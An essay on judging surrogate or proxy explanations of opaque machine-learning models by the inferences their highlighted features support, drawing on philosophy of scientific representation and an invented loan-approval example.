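# Judging an explanation by the inferences its highlighted features support

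## Explaining an opaque model with a simpler one

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes a description of a case and returns an output, such as a risk score or a decision to grant a loan. The items in the description, such as a patient's age or an applicant's income, are the model's features. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that the people who rely on them do not know, and often could not know, all the steps that lead from the features to the output. Some are too big to follow, with millions of values that depend on one another. Others can be used only through a company's interface, which lets outsiders submit a case and get an output but not see the steps in between.

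Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make opaque models understandable. One established method is to build a much simpler model whose outputs mostly match those of the opaque model, and then study the simpler model instead. The opaque model is called the *target model* and the simpler one the *proxy model*, though researchers also call proxy models surrogate, interpretative or approximation models. Researchers have been building them for decades. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites examples from 1995.

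A readable proxy shows only a few features. A reader uses them to draw conclusions about the target model, such as which cases it will reject or what would have changed its output in a given case. One way to judge the explanation is by how reliably those conclusions are true of the target.

A proxy for a diabetes predictor describes the predictor and only indirectly the disease, so it can match the predictor closely and still be wrong about the disease. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple proxies to the outputs of neural networks and found that a proxy could reproduce a network closely while missing whatever made the network more accurate than simpler models. In several cases, the close-fitting proxy predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

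### Building a proxy

In the notation of *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018), one passes a set of inputs X through the target model g, records the outputs g(X), and trains a decision tree h on those pairs so that h(X) ≈ g(X). The labels are the target's outputs rather than the real outcomes used in ordinary training, so the tree learns to reproduce those outputs whether or not they are right.

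A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no questions about features that ends in an output. Two other common forms are the rule list, a series of if-then statements that the reader checks in order until one applies, and the linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, worked the recipe out for a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees. The forest sorted patients into high and low risk of type II diabetes from 384 features: diagnosis codes, prescriptions and demographic facts. The researchers first estimated from the patient records how the features are distributed. Their proxy starts as a single leaf that gives every patient the forest's most common output. The algorithm then splits a leaf in two with a question of the form "is feature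 *i* at most *t*?". To find the best question it generates artificial patients who would land in that leaf, queries the forest about each of them, and looks for the split that most reduces the Gini impurity,

1 − Σ p(y)²,

where p(y) is the share of patients in a group to whom the forest gives output y, and each group counts in proportion to its size. A group that the forest divides half and half has an impurity of 0.5, and a group on which it always gives the same output has an impurity of 0. The algorithm goes on splitting until the tree reaches a size the researcher has chosen. The artificial patients matter because there were only 404 real ones to train on, and every split leaves fewer of them in each branch.

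The next step is to check the proxy's *fidelity*, which is how often it gives the same output as the target on cases not used to build it. According to *Unifying VXAI*, this is a common test of a proxy. High fidelity ought to mean that answers read off the proxy are also true of the target. Bastani and colleagues tested this with four questions about diabetes risk, such as "does getting this group to quit smoking lower its risk?". The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and those from a rival rule list matched on three. Four questions are far too few to rank trees against rule lists, but most people who build proxies don't compare such answers with the target's at all.

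The tree shows which features it uses. On one branch, for patients over 50 with high cholesterol, a diagnosis of fungal nail infection or any of several other conditions moved the patient from high risk to low. A physician told the researchers that none of these conditions has a known link to diabetes, and guessed that such patients had at least seen a doctor in the past year, who may have urged them to do something about their risk. The forest had the same pattern, which is worrying because the forest was classifying as low risk some of the patients who most needed preventive care.

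The diabetes tree is a global proxy, which means it approximates the forest across the whole range of patients. A local proxy approximates the target only in the neighbourhood of one case. The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016. It switches the features of the case on and off, records how the target's output changes, and fits a linear model to the results, weighting each variant by its distance from the original. Narrowing the scope makes the approximation more accurate. A target may separate approvals from refusals along a winding boundary that no straight line could follow, but a short stretch of it can be almost straight, as *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates. Conclusions drawn from the line hold only near that stretch. Every proxy has a *domain of validity*, the range of inputs and questions over which its reader can rely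 on it, and a local proxy has a small one.

### Deciding what to leave in

A perfect proxy exists for some target models. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer (2020) showed how to turn any random forest into a single decision tree that gives the same output on every input. But even the smallest such tree may be much too large for a person to follow, in which case it explains no more than the forest did. Somebody therefore has to decide how much of the forest to keep. The diabetes tree shown to users had 31 nodes, 15 of which were questions, so it could show at most 15 of the forest's 384 features.

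A simpler model, or proxy, usually matches the opaque model more closely when it keeps more terms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had a language model write proxies for 32 models that predict how stroke patients fare, using only those models' answers to its queries. The proxies captured on average 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs (R²), compared with 95.9% for proxies that an analyst had fitted by standard methods, but they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. Whether the closer match justifies the extra terms depends on who has to read the proxy.

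Besides size, the researcher must choose what to compare the input with. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, give the example of someone who wants to know how much her salary mattered to a loan decision. A method like LIME removes the salary and measures the change in output, but a target model that accepts only valid salaries gives no output without one. The researcher has to substitute another salary, and it is unclear which. Pixels can't be removed from an image either, so the method has to alter them. If it paints regions grey, grey pixels seem to have no effect. If it blurs them, the target seems to use only fine texture and not colour. The target is the same in both cases, so the highlighted features differ only because of the researcher's choice of comparison.

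The same extraction procedure can highlight different features each time it is run. Bastani and colleagues used one that draws fresh artificial patients on each run to extract ten trees from the diabetes forest, then measured the fraction of corresponding nodes that used the same test. With 20,000 samples, the average was 0.67, compared with 0.25 for an older method, so about a third of the tests still differed from one tree to the next. People shown different trees would therefore come away with somewhat different lists of what matters to the forest. If the forest does not determine a single list, it is fair to ask what would make one list better than another.

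### A warning and a recommendation

In a 2019 conference paper, Mittelstadt and colleagues argued that a simple proxy for an opaque model is more like a scientific model than an explanation. Their example is Newtonian physics, which works for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. This does no harm to an engineer who knows where it fails. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, they sort a model's properties into those that match the thing modelled, those that do not, and those nobody has checked yet. An expert who has tested a proxy may be able to sort its properties this way, but someone who has just been refused a loan cannot, and may mistake an approximation that holds near their own case for an account of how the whole model works. For people in that position, Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer contrastive explanations, which name a nearby case that would have received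 a different output ("with this much more income you would have got the loan"). Such a case can be computed on the opaque model itself, without an approximation, though they concede that a single alternative may not be one the person cares about.

Páez replied later that year in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He accepted the comparison with scientific models but thought it a reason to build more proxies: "My view is exactly the opposite." He argued that a strictly true explanation of a black box's decisions is out of reach, and that people in the sciences have long understood complicated things through models that are partly false. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels to make the network easy to grasp, but it still has to have the right lines, stations and intersections. He was less impressed by methods that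 only vary the inputs and watch the outputs. He argued that they give the user poorly supported generalizations, whereas sound reasoning about what would have happened requires some grasp of how the model works.

The disagreement is narrower than Páez's sentence suggests. He quotes the warning about a proxy's limits with approval and says a proxy should be used only if its user is open about them. The two papers disagree about whether a lay reader can learn enough about those limits to use the proxy safely, and in 2019 there was little evidence either way. Páez himself complained that few studies had examined which kinds of proxy people understand, and one that he cites had tested only 51 business students, on credit-scoring problems, with extremely simple proxies.

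Neither paper settles which features a proxy should show. For Páez, a proxy is appropriate when it fits the target accurately and reliably, comes with enough information about its limits, and is comprehensible to its intended user. A subway map clearly keeps the stations and drops the true distances because passengers need to know where to change trains, but the reasons for choosing a proxy's features are often not obvious, and several proxies with different features may meet his conditions equally well. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Páez addresses this difficulty. He points to the "Rashomon effect", the existence of many equally accurate simple models that use different features and weights, and concludes that a proxy's structure alone cannot account for its value. He looks instead to what its users can do with it, including whether they can draw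 correct inferences about the target.

### Two proxies for one loan model

An invented lender illustrates the difficulty with an example small enough to check by hand. The target approves a loan when income minus twice the debt is at least 20, with all amounts in thousands. A real investigator would see only approvals and refusals, not this rule, but the example has to state it. Proxy A approves an applicant when income is at least 35 and debt is at most 7. Proxy B approves homeowners, although the target ignores home ownership. Suppose that each proxy agrees with the target on 95 of 100 past applicants.

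Proxy A can err only by refusing people the target would approve. The weakest application it approves, with an income of 35 and a debt of 7, scores 35 − 14 = 21 on the target's rule, so the target approves everyone proxy A approves. Its five misses include someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 15, who scores 30. Proxy B reaches 95 because, among these hundred people, nearly all the homeowners happened to have enough income for their debts and nearly all the renters did not. If the lender starts taking applications from a city where well-paid people rent, proxy B may agree with the target far less often, even if the target has not changed.

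The two proxies are tied on fidelity, but it seems natural to ask which of them explains the target better. We cannot tell from a count of matching outputs, because it does not record which features produced them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how far agreement on outputs can differ from agreement on reasons. They gave eleven language models yes/no questions about short passages and compared the models in pairs. For each pair, they measured how closely the two models' leanings towards one answer correlated across questions, and how closely the changes in those leanings correlated when they deleted one piece of the prompt at a time. The median correlation (r²) was 0.72 for the leanings and 0.45 for the changes. The gap narrowed when the researchers took the correct answer into account, and it reversed for questions that both models got right.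 Part of the agreement on outputs therefore came from the models settling on the same answers, which they could do while relying on different parts of the passage. These were large language models standing in for one another, so the figures do not carry over to small trees.

A renter with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 scores 16, so the target refuses her, as do both proxies. If she used proxy A to work out how to get the loan, she would conclude that she should cut her debt to 7. That would work, since she would then score 26, although cutting it to 10 would have been enough. From proxy B she would conclude that she should buy a home, but the target would still refuse her if her income and debt stayed the same. Both proxies match the target on her application, so the figure of 95 does not reflect that only proxy A led her to a change that works.

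## What it means for highlighted features to support an inference

The renter in the loan example drew a conclusion about the lender's model by examining only a proxy. Philosophers of science call this *surrogative reasoning*, a term Chris Swoyer introduced in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991). Someone who uses an underground map does the same when she works out which train to catch by looking at coloured lines on paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, any acceptable theory of how scientific models represent must account for such reasoning. Swoyer held that a representation shares a structure with the thing it depicts.

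### From a map to a conclusion

Suárez (2004), in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, dropped the requirement that a model share its target's structure, arguing that a model can be quite unlike its target and still lead to true conclusions about it. He instead required that people use the model to stand for the target, and that the model allow a competent and informed person to draw specific inferences about the target that an arbitrary sign would not have supported equally well. If a sheet of paper stands for the sea and two pens stand for ships, moving the pens shows that the ships' paths can cross and that they may crash. Nobody could work that out if the pens stood for the sea and the paper for the ships. The conclusions do not have to be true. For example, a photograph of Suárez waving a Union Jack in a crowd might lead a sensible observer to infer, wrongly, that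 he is British.

Contessa (2007) introduced terms for this difference in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*. A surrogative inference is *valid* if the rules for reading the representation permit it, and *sound* if it is valid and its conclusion is also true of the target. On the standard reading of the London Underground map, a line joining two stations means that direct trains run between them, and no line means that none do. A 1930s map has no line joining Euston and Oxford Circus, so the inference that no direct train runs between them is valid. It is unsound today because the Victoria line now connects them. A tourist might be misled, but someone who knows the map's age can still use its lines and conclude nothing from the missing ones. "Permitted" is a clearer word than "valid" for what Contessa means, because a valid inference in this sense can have a false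 conclusion, whereas "validity" in "domain of validity" does concern truth.

A representation can easily permit false inferences. Contessa imagines someone who uses Rutherford's model of the atom to represent a hockey puck on a frozen pond, with the electron standing for the puck and the nucleus for the ice. The rules then permit the inference that the puck orbits the ice. Contessa accepts that this is a representation, though presumably every conclusion drawn from it is false. So the fact that people can draw conclusions about the target from a proxy does not make the proxy a good one, and they can draw as many from proxy B as from proxy A.

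On Nguyen's (2020) view, as Sullivan describes it in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, a very simple scientific model represents its target by licensing true inferences, provided that its user has a way of translating facts about the model into claims about the target. The translated claim can be weaker than the fact about the model. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, pieces on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are of the same kind, and the board always ends up segregated. The appropriate inference is that a city whose residents have even a weak preference for neighbours of the same kind is susceptible to segregation, not that every city will become segregated. *Representation and Artefactualism* (Sartori, 2026) defends an account that calls the translation a "key". The key links the features that a model exemplifies, as a paint chip exemplifies its colour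 by displaying it, to the features that users ascribe to the target. Users may be wrong to ascribe those features.

These philosophers were mostly writing about scientific models, which represent things in the world. Páez applied the idea to proxies, which are models that represent other models. Anyone measuring how often people draw correct inferences from a proxy must first decide which inferences to count.

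### Five things to specify

None of these authors gives the following definition, but it combines what they say with what a test would need. A proxy's highlighted features support inferences about the target if a given *user*, who reads the proxy by a given *rule* to answer a given *class of questions* about cases in a given *domain*, gets answers that are false of the target no more than a stated fraction of the time, the *error rate*. Let g be the target and h the proxy, and draw a case x from the domain and a question q from the class. If R(h, x, q) is the answer the user reads off the proxy and T(g, x, q) is the true answer, the condition is

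P( R(h, x, q) ≠ T(g, x, q) | the rule gives an answer ) ≤ ε.

The simplest reading rule is two-way, so the reader always concludes that the target's output is the same as the proxy's. Under a one-way rule for proxy A, the reader would conclude that the target approves whenever proxy A does, but would conclude nothing when proxy A refuses. A careful reader of the old Underground map does something similar. Contessa would say that this reader follows the same rule as the tourist but ignores some of the inferences it permits. For measuring errors, though, it is simpler to write the restriction into the rule.

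Which questions to include depends on what people want to know. Páez points out that a patient given a diabetes score wants to know what she could change to lower it, while an examiner wants to know whether the model uses features that are illegal or unethical to use. A proxy may answer one of these questions reliably but not the other. The domain has to include which cases can occur and how common each kind is, because how often proxy B agrees with the target depends on the mix of applicants.

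An error rate alone would favour a rule that rarely answers. Suárez distinguishes a true representation, which licenses no false conclusions, from a complete one, which also licenses every true conclusion about the target. A proxy small enough to read will not be complete, so anyone who reports its error rate should also report how often the rule answered.

Measuring a proxy's error rate requires checking its answers against the target's. Zamora Bonilla (2025), in *Models, representation, and idealization*, argues that a good model is one that allows successful inferences, and that scientists learn whether it does so from the target, not the model. An investigator can check a proxy fairly easily by altering a case, giving it to both the proxy and the target, and comparing their answers, but she has to do this many times. On a test of only four questions, like Bastani and colleagues', a proxy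 that is wrong half the time has a one in sixteen chance of getting them all right. If she drew 300 questions at random and found no errors, she could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%, since a proxy with a 1% error rate would pass that test only about 5% of the time.

The definition includes the user because two people can get different error rates from the same proxy. The lender's analyst knows that proxy A errs only by refusing people, so she trusts only its approvals. An applicant who receives proxy A in a letter will probably trust its refusals too. A proxy with 128 terms, like those in Liu and Yang's stroke study, may be reliable for someone with a computer but useless to a doctor at the bedside. Suárez holds that when an untrained or uninformed person misapplies a good representation, the fault lies entirely with that person. That seems right for his example, an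 equation from quantum physics, but a lender could hardly defend a misleading letter by saying that a statistician would have understood it. An explanation meant for applicants should be judged by the errors applicants make when they use it.

### One applicant's what-if questions

An applicant rents her home, earns 36 and owes 10, in thousands as before. The target approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least 20. She scores 36 − 2 × 10 = 16, so the target refuses her, and so do both proxies. The table shows what would happen after each of four changes.

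| Change | Target | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay 5 | 36 − 10 = 26, approves | approves | refuses |
| Repay 2 | 36 − 16 = 20, approves | refuses | refuses |
| Earn 4 more | 40 − 20 = 20, approves | refuses | refuses |
| Buy a home, with income and debt unchanged | 36 − 20 = 16, refuses | refuses | approves |

If she reads the proxies both ways, she answers two of the four questions correctly with proxy A and none with proxy B. She would rightly conclude from proxy A that repaying 5 would get her the loan. She would wrongly conclude from proxy B that repaying 5 would not get her the loan and that buying a home would. These counts are not error rates, because the four questions were hand-picked.

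Under the one-way rule, proxy A answers only the question about repaying 5, and answers it correctly. Everyone it approves scores at least 21 on the target's rule, so its error rate on questions of the form "would this change be enough?" is zero over all possible incomes and debts, as long as the lender keeps the same model. However, it often gives no answer.

If the applicant read proxy A both ways, she would think that she had to repay at least 3, when 2 is enough, and that no pay rise could help while she still owed 10, when a rise of 4 would do. Proxy A is unreliable on questions about trading income against debt because it tests the two separately, whereas in the target a higher income makes up for a larger debt. For example, the target would approve someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 9, who scores 22, but proxy A refuses her, and she might never apply if she believed it.

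Proxy B supports no such one-way rule. It approves homeowners whatever their income and debt, so its approvals can be wrong as easily as its refusals. A broker can still use it to estimate how many applicants will get loans in a group much like the hundred past ones, and expect it to be right about roughly 95% of them, but she could not use it to advise any applicant on what to change.

An examiner might ask whether the lender takes home ownership into account. From proxy B, she would wrongly conclude that it does. Proxy A does not include home ownership, and if she inferred from this that the target ignores it, she would be correct. But that inference is risky for proxies in general. The diabetes forest, for example, may use some of the hundreds of features that its small tree leaves out.

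### Fidelity, plausibility, faithfulness and similarity

Fidelity is the special case of this standard in which the only question is what the target outputs for a given case, the reading rule works both ways, the domain is the population the test cases came from, and the error rate is one minus the fidelity. Proxies A and B have the same fidelity but differ on nearly everything else the applicant might ask. A proxy with low fidelity can still support sound inferences. Suppose a third proxy approves only people who earn at least 60 and owe at most 5. It refuses many people whom the target approves, so its fidelity may be poor. But everyone it approves scores at least 50, so an applicant who only infers the target's approval from the proxy's approval will never be wrong.

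Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is true. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, gives the example of the notes Amazon attaches to its recommendations, which might say that people who bought one product also bought another. If Amazon wants customers to trust the site or buy more, it can compare different notes and keep the one that works best, whether or not it matches how the recommendation system works. Many readers may find proxy B quite plausible because they expect lenders to like homeowners. The diabetes tree's branch on fungal nail infections, by contrast, was medically implausible but supported a sound inference about the forest.

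"Faithfulness" has two meanings. Contessa calls a representation faithful to the extent that the inferences it permits are sound, which is close to the standard defined here. In explainable AI, faithfulness usually means how well an explanation matches the process that produces the target's output. Proxy A is not very faithful in this second sense, because the target computes a single score and applies no separate limits to income and debt. Yet the one-way rule makes the proxy perfectly reliable on whether a change would be enough. The statement "the decision depended on your income and your debt" is entirely faithful in the second sense, but the applicant can't tell from it whether repaying 5 would get her the loan.

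Structural similarity, which Swoyer relied on, is not necessary either. Sullivan recounts Nguyen's example of two photographs of Barack Obama, one normal and one with its colours inverted. The inverted one looks less like him, but anyone who knows to reverse the colours can infer the same things about him from both. Páez notes that a proxy and its target may not be the same type of algorithm. Similarity also does not guarantee reliable answers. A proxy that approves people when income minus *half* the debt is at least 20 has the same form as the lender's rule, with one number changed. It gives our applicant a score of 31, so she would wrongly conclude that she already qualifies.

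### True of the model, false of the world

An inference can be sound about a model but false about the things it models. Sullivan's 2022 chapter discusses a well-known medical case in which researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat them and let the others recover at home. A rule-based model trained on patient records gave those with asthma a very low risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment kept most of them alive. Someone reading the rules could soundly infer that adding asthma to a patient's record would lower the predicted risk. But it would be wrong to infer that patients with asthma could safely stay at home, and some might die if hospitals acted on that inference.

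The researchers decided not to use the network. As far as Sullivan knows, nobody applied explanation methods to it directly; the researchers assumed that it had learned much the same thing as the rules. They had good grounds for rejecting the inference from the network to patients, but their inference from the rules to the network remained a sensible guess.

Sullivan calls the doubt about the second step *link uncertainty*. It is high when there is little outside evidence connecting the features a model relies on to the phenomenon we want to understand. She argues that most of the problems people attribute to opacity are due to link uncertainty. On her view, someone who knows which broad features a model uses, and has good independent evidence connecting them to the phenomenon, can learn from the model without following its inner workings. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how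 much harm a mistake would do, and in the pneumonia case patients could die. Her argument assumes that existing methods can reliably identify the features a model uses. The pneumonia case doesn't show that they can, because nobody tried them on the network.

Making a proxy more accurate does not reduce link uncertainty. If the network had learned the asthma pattern, a perfect proxy would have reproduced it. For questions that make sense about both the model and the world, the two error rates at worst add up. If 5% of the proxy's answers are false of the model and 10% of the model's answers are false of the world, at most 15% of the proxy's answers are false of the world. The second rate is usually much harder to measure, because an investigator can repeatedly change the asthma entry in a record and resubmit it to the model, but she can't give a patient asthma to observe its effect.

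Sullivan's paper on machine-learning models as representations describes the same two steps for a network that classifies photographs of moles. An explanation method first identifies features that led the network to classify a mole as a melanoma, such as differences in pigmentation. A researcher then has to translate that finding into a claim about skin. The appropriate claim is the weaker one that such differences may be a sign of melanoma, which gives a doctor a reason to investigate but does not establish a diagnosis.

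Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) show in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* how to use a model to answer some questions about the world. They distinguish auditing a model from using it for scientific inference. An auditor checks the model's behaviour against the facts or against legal and ethical standards, and may care how it treats combinations of features that never occur in reality. A scientist who wants to learn about the world should care only about behaviour that corresponds to something in the world. They advise her to start with a question about the world and ask whether even the best possible predictor could answer it, because if it could not, no explanation of an actual model will.

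Their example is an imaginary researcher who wants to know how school pupils' grades in mathematics are related to their grades in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear model that uses only the Portuguese grade has a mean squared error of 16.0 on test data. A neural network that uses all the available information about the pupils reduces it to 8.9, but its internal weights do not correspond to anything about the pupils. She therefore takes the pupils with a given Portuguese grade and averages the network's predictions for them:

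E[ m(X) | Portuguese grade = p ],

where m is the network and X is everything recorded about a pupil. If m were the best possible predictor, this average would be exactly the expected mathematics grade of pupils with that Portuguese grade. An actual network only approximates the best predictor, and she has a limited number of pupils to average over, so Freiesleben and colleagues calculate confidence bands that allow for both sources of error. The bands are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range. Few pupils scored below 8, for instance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network and not from the averaging. The bands also depend on an assumption that the researchers say nobody can test, which is that the training method would find the best predictor on average.

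Within that range she can predict a pupil's mathematics grade from the pupil's Portuguese grade. She can't conclude that coaching the pupil in Portuguese would improve her mathematics, because without further assumptions the method reveals only associations. The loan applicant can better answer her question about repaying 5, since the lender's decision depends only on the figures that go into its model, and changing the figures changes the decision. But even if the lender showed her the model, she couldn't use it to work out whether a smaller debt would make her more likely to pay back the new loan, because that depends on how borrowers behave.

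## How a partly false proxy can lead to true conclusions

Proxy A misdescribes the lender's model by setting separate limits on income and debt, which the lender weighs against each other in a single score. An applicant who relies only on the proxy's approvals still never draws a false conclusion. Some critics hold that a model that works differently from its target cannot explain the target's decisions. They compare such a model to a rationalization, a reason made up afterwards for a decision that had other causes.

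### The rationalization objection

The philosopher Will Fleisher set out the objection in 2022 as an argument with three premises:

1. A proxy does not compute the same function as its target.
2. A proxy sometimes gives a different output from its target.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives people no significant understanding of the target.

The first two faults are hard to deny in any proxy small enough to read. A tree with 15 questions does not work like a forest, and its predictions will sometimes differ from the forest's. The dispute is therefore about whether these faults matter as much as critics claim.

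The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks a proxy's errors matter a great deal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), she writes that "Explanations must be wrong," because an explanation that matched everything the opaque model computes would be the same model, and nobody would need the opaque one. If a proxy is wrong 10% of the time, she concludes, people can trust neither the proxy nor the model behind it. She adds that a proxy can perform almost identically to its target while using completely different features. For decisions such as bail and parole, she recommends models that people can read directly.

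*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes how a proxy may have misled people about features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that race was important in the model. But COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way, and once analysts allow for this, they find no evidence that it depends on race as ProPublica claimed. A linear model can't fit a curved relationship with age, so any feature correlated with age can pick up what the model misses. Better fidelity would not necessarily have helped, because when features are correlated, a proxy can match every output and still use entirely different features from the target, as *How do I fool you?* (2019) points out. For example, proxy B would have scored 100 out of 100 if every past homeowner had qualified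 for the loan and every renter had not.

Rudin's point about features is stronger than her point about the 10%. It matters where a proxy's errors are. Proxy A's errors are all refusals, so anyone who knows this can avoid them. A proxy whose errors could be anywhere is much less useful. Rudin's advice to use a readable model is also good where one performs well enough. Páez describes a checklist for bail decisions that uses only a defendant's age and previous failures to appear in court. On a dataset of 165,000 cases, it did as well as random forests with 64 features. But someone an opaque model has just refused did not choose the model, and still wants to know why it refused them.

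### Fitting a line near one case

Fleisher's main example of a proxy that can give understanding is LIME, the local method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain single predictions of any classifier. Its linear model g is the one that makes this sum as small as possible over many altered copies of the case:

Σ w(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the target's output for it, and w(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The user then sees a short list of the features that count most in g. For a photograph, the user sees the regions that count most, with the rest greyed out.

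For a classifier, f(z) is the probability of the class being explained. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this is slightly awkward, because a linear model can predict any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Fitting g to the logit, a rescaled probability with no upper or lower limit, fixes this, but the weights then describe changes in the logit, which are harder to relate to the decision.

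A stripped-down version of the method is easy to try on the invented lender, with approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The applicant from before earns 36, owes 10 and rents. Move her income up or down by 6 and her debt up or down by 4, and make her either a renter or a homeowner. That gives eight altered copies. The target approves only the two with an income of 42 and a debt of 6. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting linear model is

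g = 0.25 + (income − 36)/24 − (debt − 10)/16,

and home ownership gets a weight of zero. Treat 0.5 or more as an approval. The applicant would correctly conclude that buying a home would not help and that earning more or owing less would. She would also conclude that she had to repay 4 or earn 6 more, when repaying 2 or earning 4 more would be enough. So g is right about which features matter and in which direction, but only roughly right about the amounts. Far from her case it fails altogether. For someone who earns 72 and owes 30, g is exactly 0.5, which counts as an approval, but the target gives that person a score of 12 and refuses.

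Now suppose that the copies differ from the original by only 1 in income and 1 in debt. The highest score any of them can reach is 37 − 18 = 19, so the target refuses all eight and every weight is zero. The applicant might conclude that neither her income nor her debt made any difference. She can't tell from the weights that the zeros for income and debt hold only for tiny changes, while the zero for home ownership holds for changes of any size.

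### Fleisher's comparison with science

Fleisher grants that LIME's linear models work differently from their targets and sometimes disagree with them, but he points out that the same is true of scientific models that clearly help people understand things. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, falsely assumes that gas molecules don't attract one another. The law is inaccurate under some conditions, but students who learn it still understand gases better. An idealization is a deliberate falsehood, like this one, that serves the model's purpose.

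On his account, idealizations help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to follow. They can show what doesn't matter, as the ideal gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero. They can also remove things that do matter, so that one pattern is easier to see. His example is a model of vampire bats, which share blood with neighbours that failed to feed. The model leaves out chance and sexual reproduction by assuming an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both affect real bats, but omitting them makes it easier to see that bats that return favours do better in the long run.

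Fleisher argues that LIME does all three. Its linear models are simple, though he concedes that anyone can write down a simple model that is plainly false. The comparison with the gas law is weaker for flagging. Everyone who uses the gas law knows that molecules attract one another, so users can tell that the zero is deliberate and work out what it means. An applicant who sees a weight of zero on her debt has no such knowledge, so she cannot tell whether debt never matters or whether the method tried changes that were too small.

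He defends the restriction to small changes because people can act on them more easily than on large ones. That is a good reason if the changes are large enough to affect the decision. Otherwise, as with the changes of 1, the method hides the pattern the applicant was looking for.

Fleisher counts these three benefits as evidence only for a proxy that also predicts its target well, and he admits that LIME and other methods often highlight different features for the same decision. He concludes that there is no objection in principle to explaining a model with a proxy that is partly false. That seems right, but it leaves open whether any particular LIME explanation is good.

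### Which distortions are harmless

*Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) explains how a false model can lead people to true conclusions. A model, like a paint sample, *exemplifies* some of its features, meaning that it has them and draws attention to them. The sample card has a size and a shape, but customers know that only the colour is meant to match the paint. Diagrams of the Earth's orbit usually show a long, narrow ellipse, although the real orbit is almost a circle. Such a diagram exemplifies being an ellipse but not the ellipse's proportions. A student can correctly conclude from it that the orbit is elliptical, but will get a badly wrong answer by measuring the drawing to find how much the Earth's distance from the sun varies.

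Elgin calls a model "true enough" if it is accurate enough for its purpose. Whether a subway map qualifies depends heavily on what it is used for. Smithsonian Magazine's *Transit Users Trust Distorted Subway Maps Way Too Much* reports that the London map makes the city centre about four times larger than it is. This cannot mislead a passenger who wants to know where to change trains, because the answer depends only on the order of the stations along each line and where the lines meet, and stretching the map changes neither.

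The distortion does matter to a passenger comparing the lengths of two routes. Greater Greater Washington's *People believe subway maps over reality* reports a New York University study of London passengers who could choose between several places to change trains. When the map made the longer route look shorter, passengers were twice as likely to choose it. Even people who travelled every weekday made this mistake, so people do not necessarily learn from experience which features of a distorted model to ignore.

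A distortion is harmless if the correct answer to the question does not depend on what is distorted. It can also be harmless if it causes errors in only one direction and the reader knows which. For example, Proxy A's separate limits on income and debt can only make it too strict.

Elgin goes further and argues that leaving things out often improves understanding. The Lotka–Volterra model describes how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, but not how any species breeds, so it applies to foxes and rabbits as well as to starfish and molluscs. A detailed account of each pair would hide what they have in common. A proxy describes only one target, so it cannot show what several targets share. But a tree that merges hundreds of similar branches of a forest may show a pattern that nobody would notice in the forest, as the diabetes tree did with fungal nail infections.

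### Two kinds of idealization

Philosophers of science distinguish between idealizations partly by whether anyone intends to correct them. A *Galilean* idealization simplifies a problem that is too hard to solve at present, and scientists put the missing details back when they can. The gas law has a corrected version of this sort, which Elgin gives as

pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …,

where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. Each further term takes the forces between molecules into account in more detail. When the gas is thin enough, all the terms after the 1 are tiny and the simple law is nearly exact.

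An *Aristotelian* or minimal idealization keeps only what makes a difference to the thing being explained and permanently leaves out the rest. Michael Strevens's account treats idealization this way. Gas molecules are not perfect spheres, but on his view treating them as spheres does no harm, because their exact shape makes no difference to how pressure varies with volume. The factors that remain must be real causes.

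Páez argues that simple proxies are neither Galilean nor Aristotelian idealizations. They are not Galilean because nobody intends to correct them, since putting all the details back would reproduce the opaque model. They are not Aristotelian because many equally accurate proxies can use different features, whereas he thinks only one answer to what made a difference is correct.

An idealization used as a proxy can be worth keeping permanently. Elgin points out that physicists still use the simple gas law, even though they have a longer series with extra terms, because those terms are often irrelevant. Fleisher's defence of LIME therefore does not require anyone to correct LIME later.

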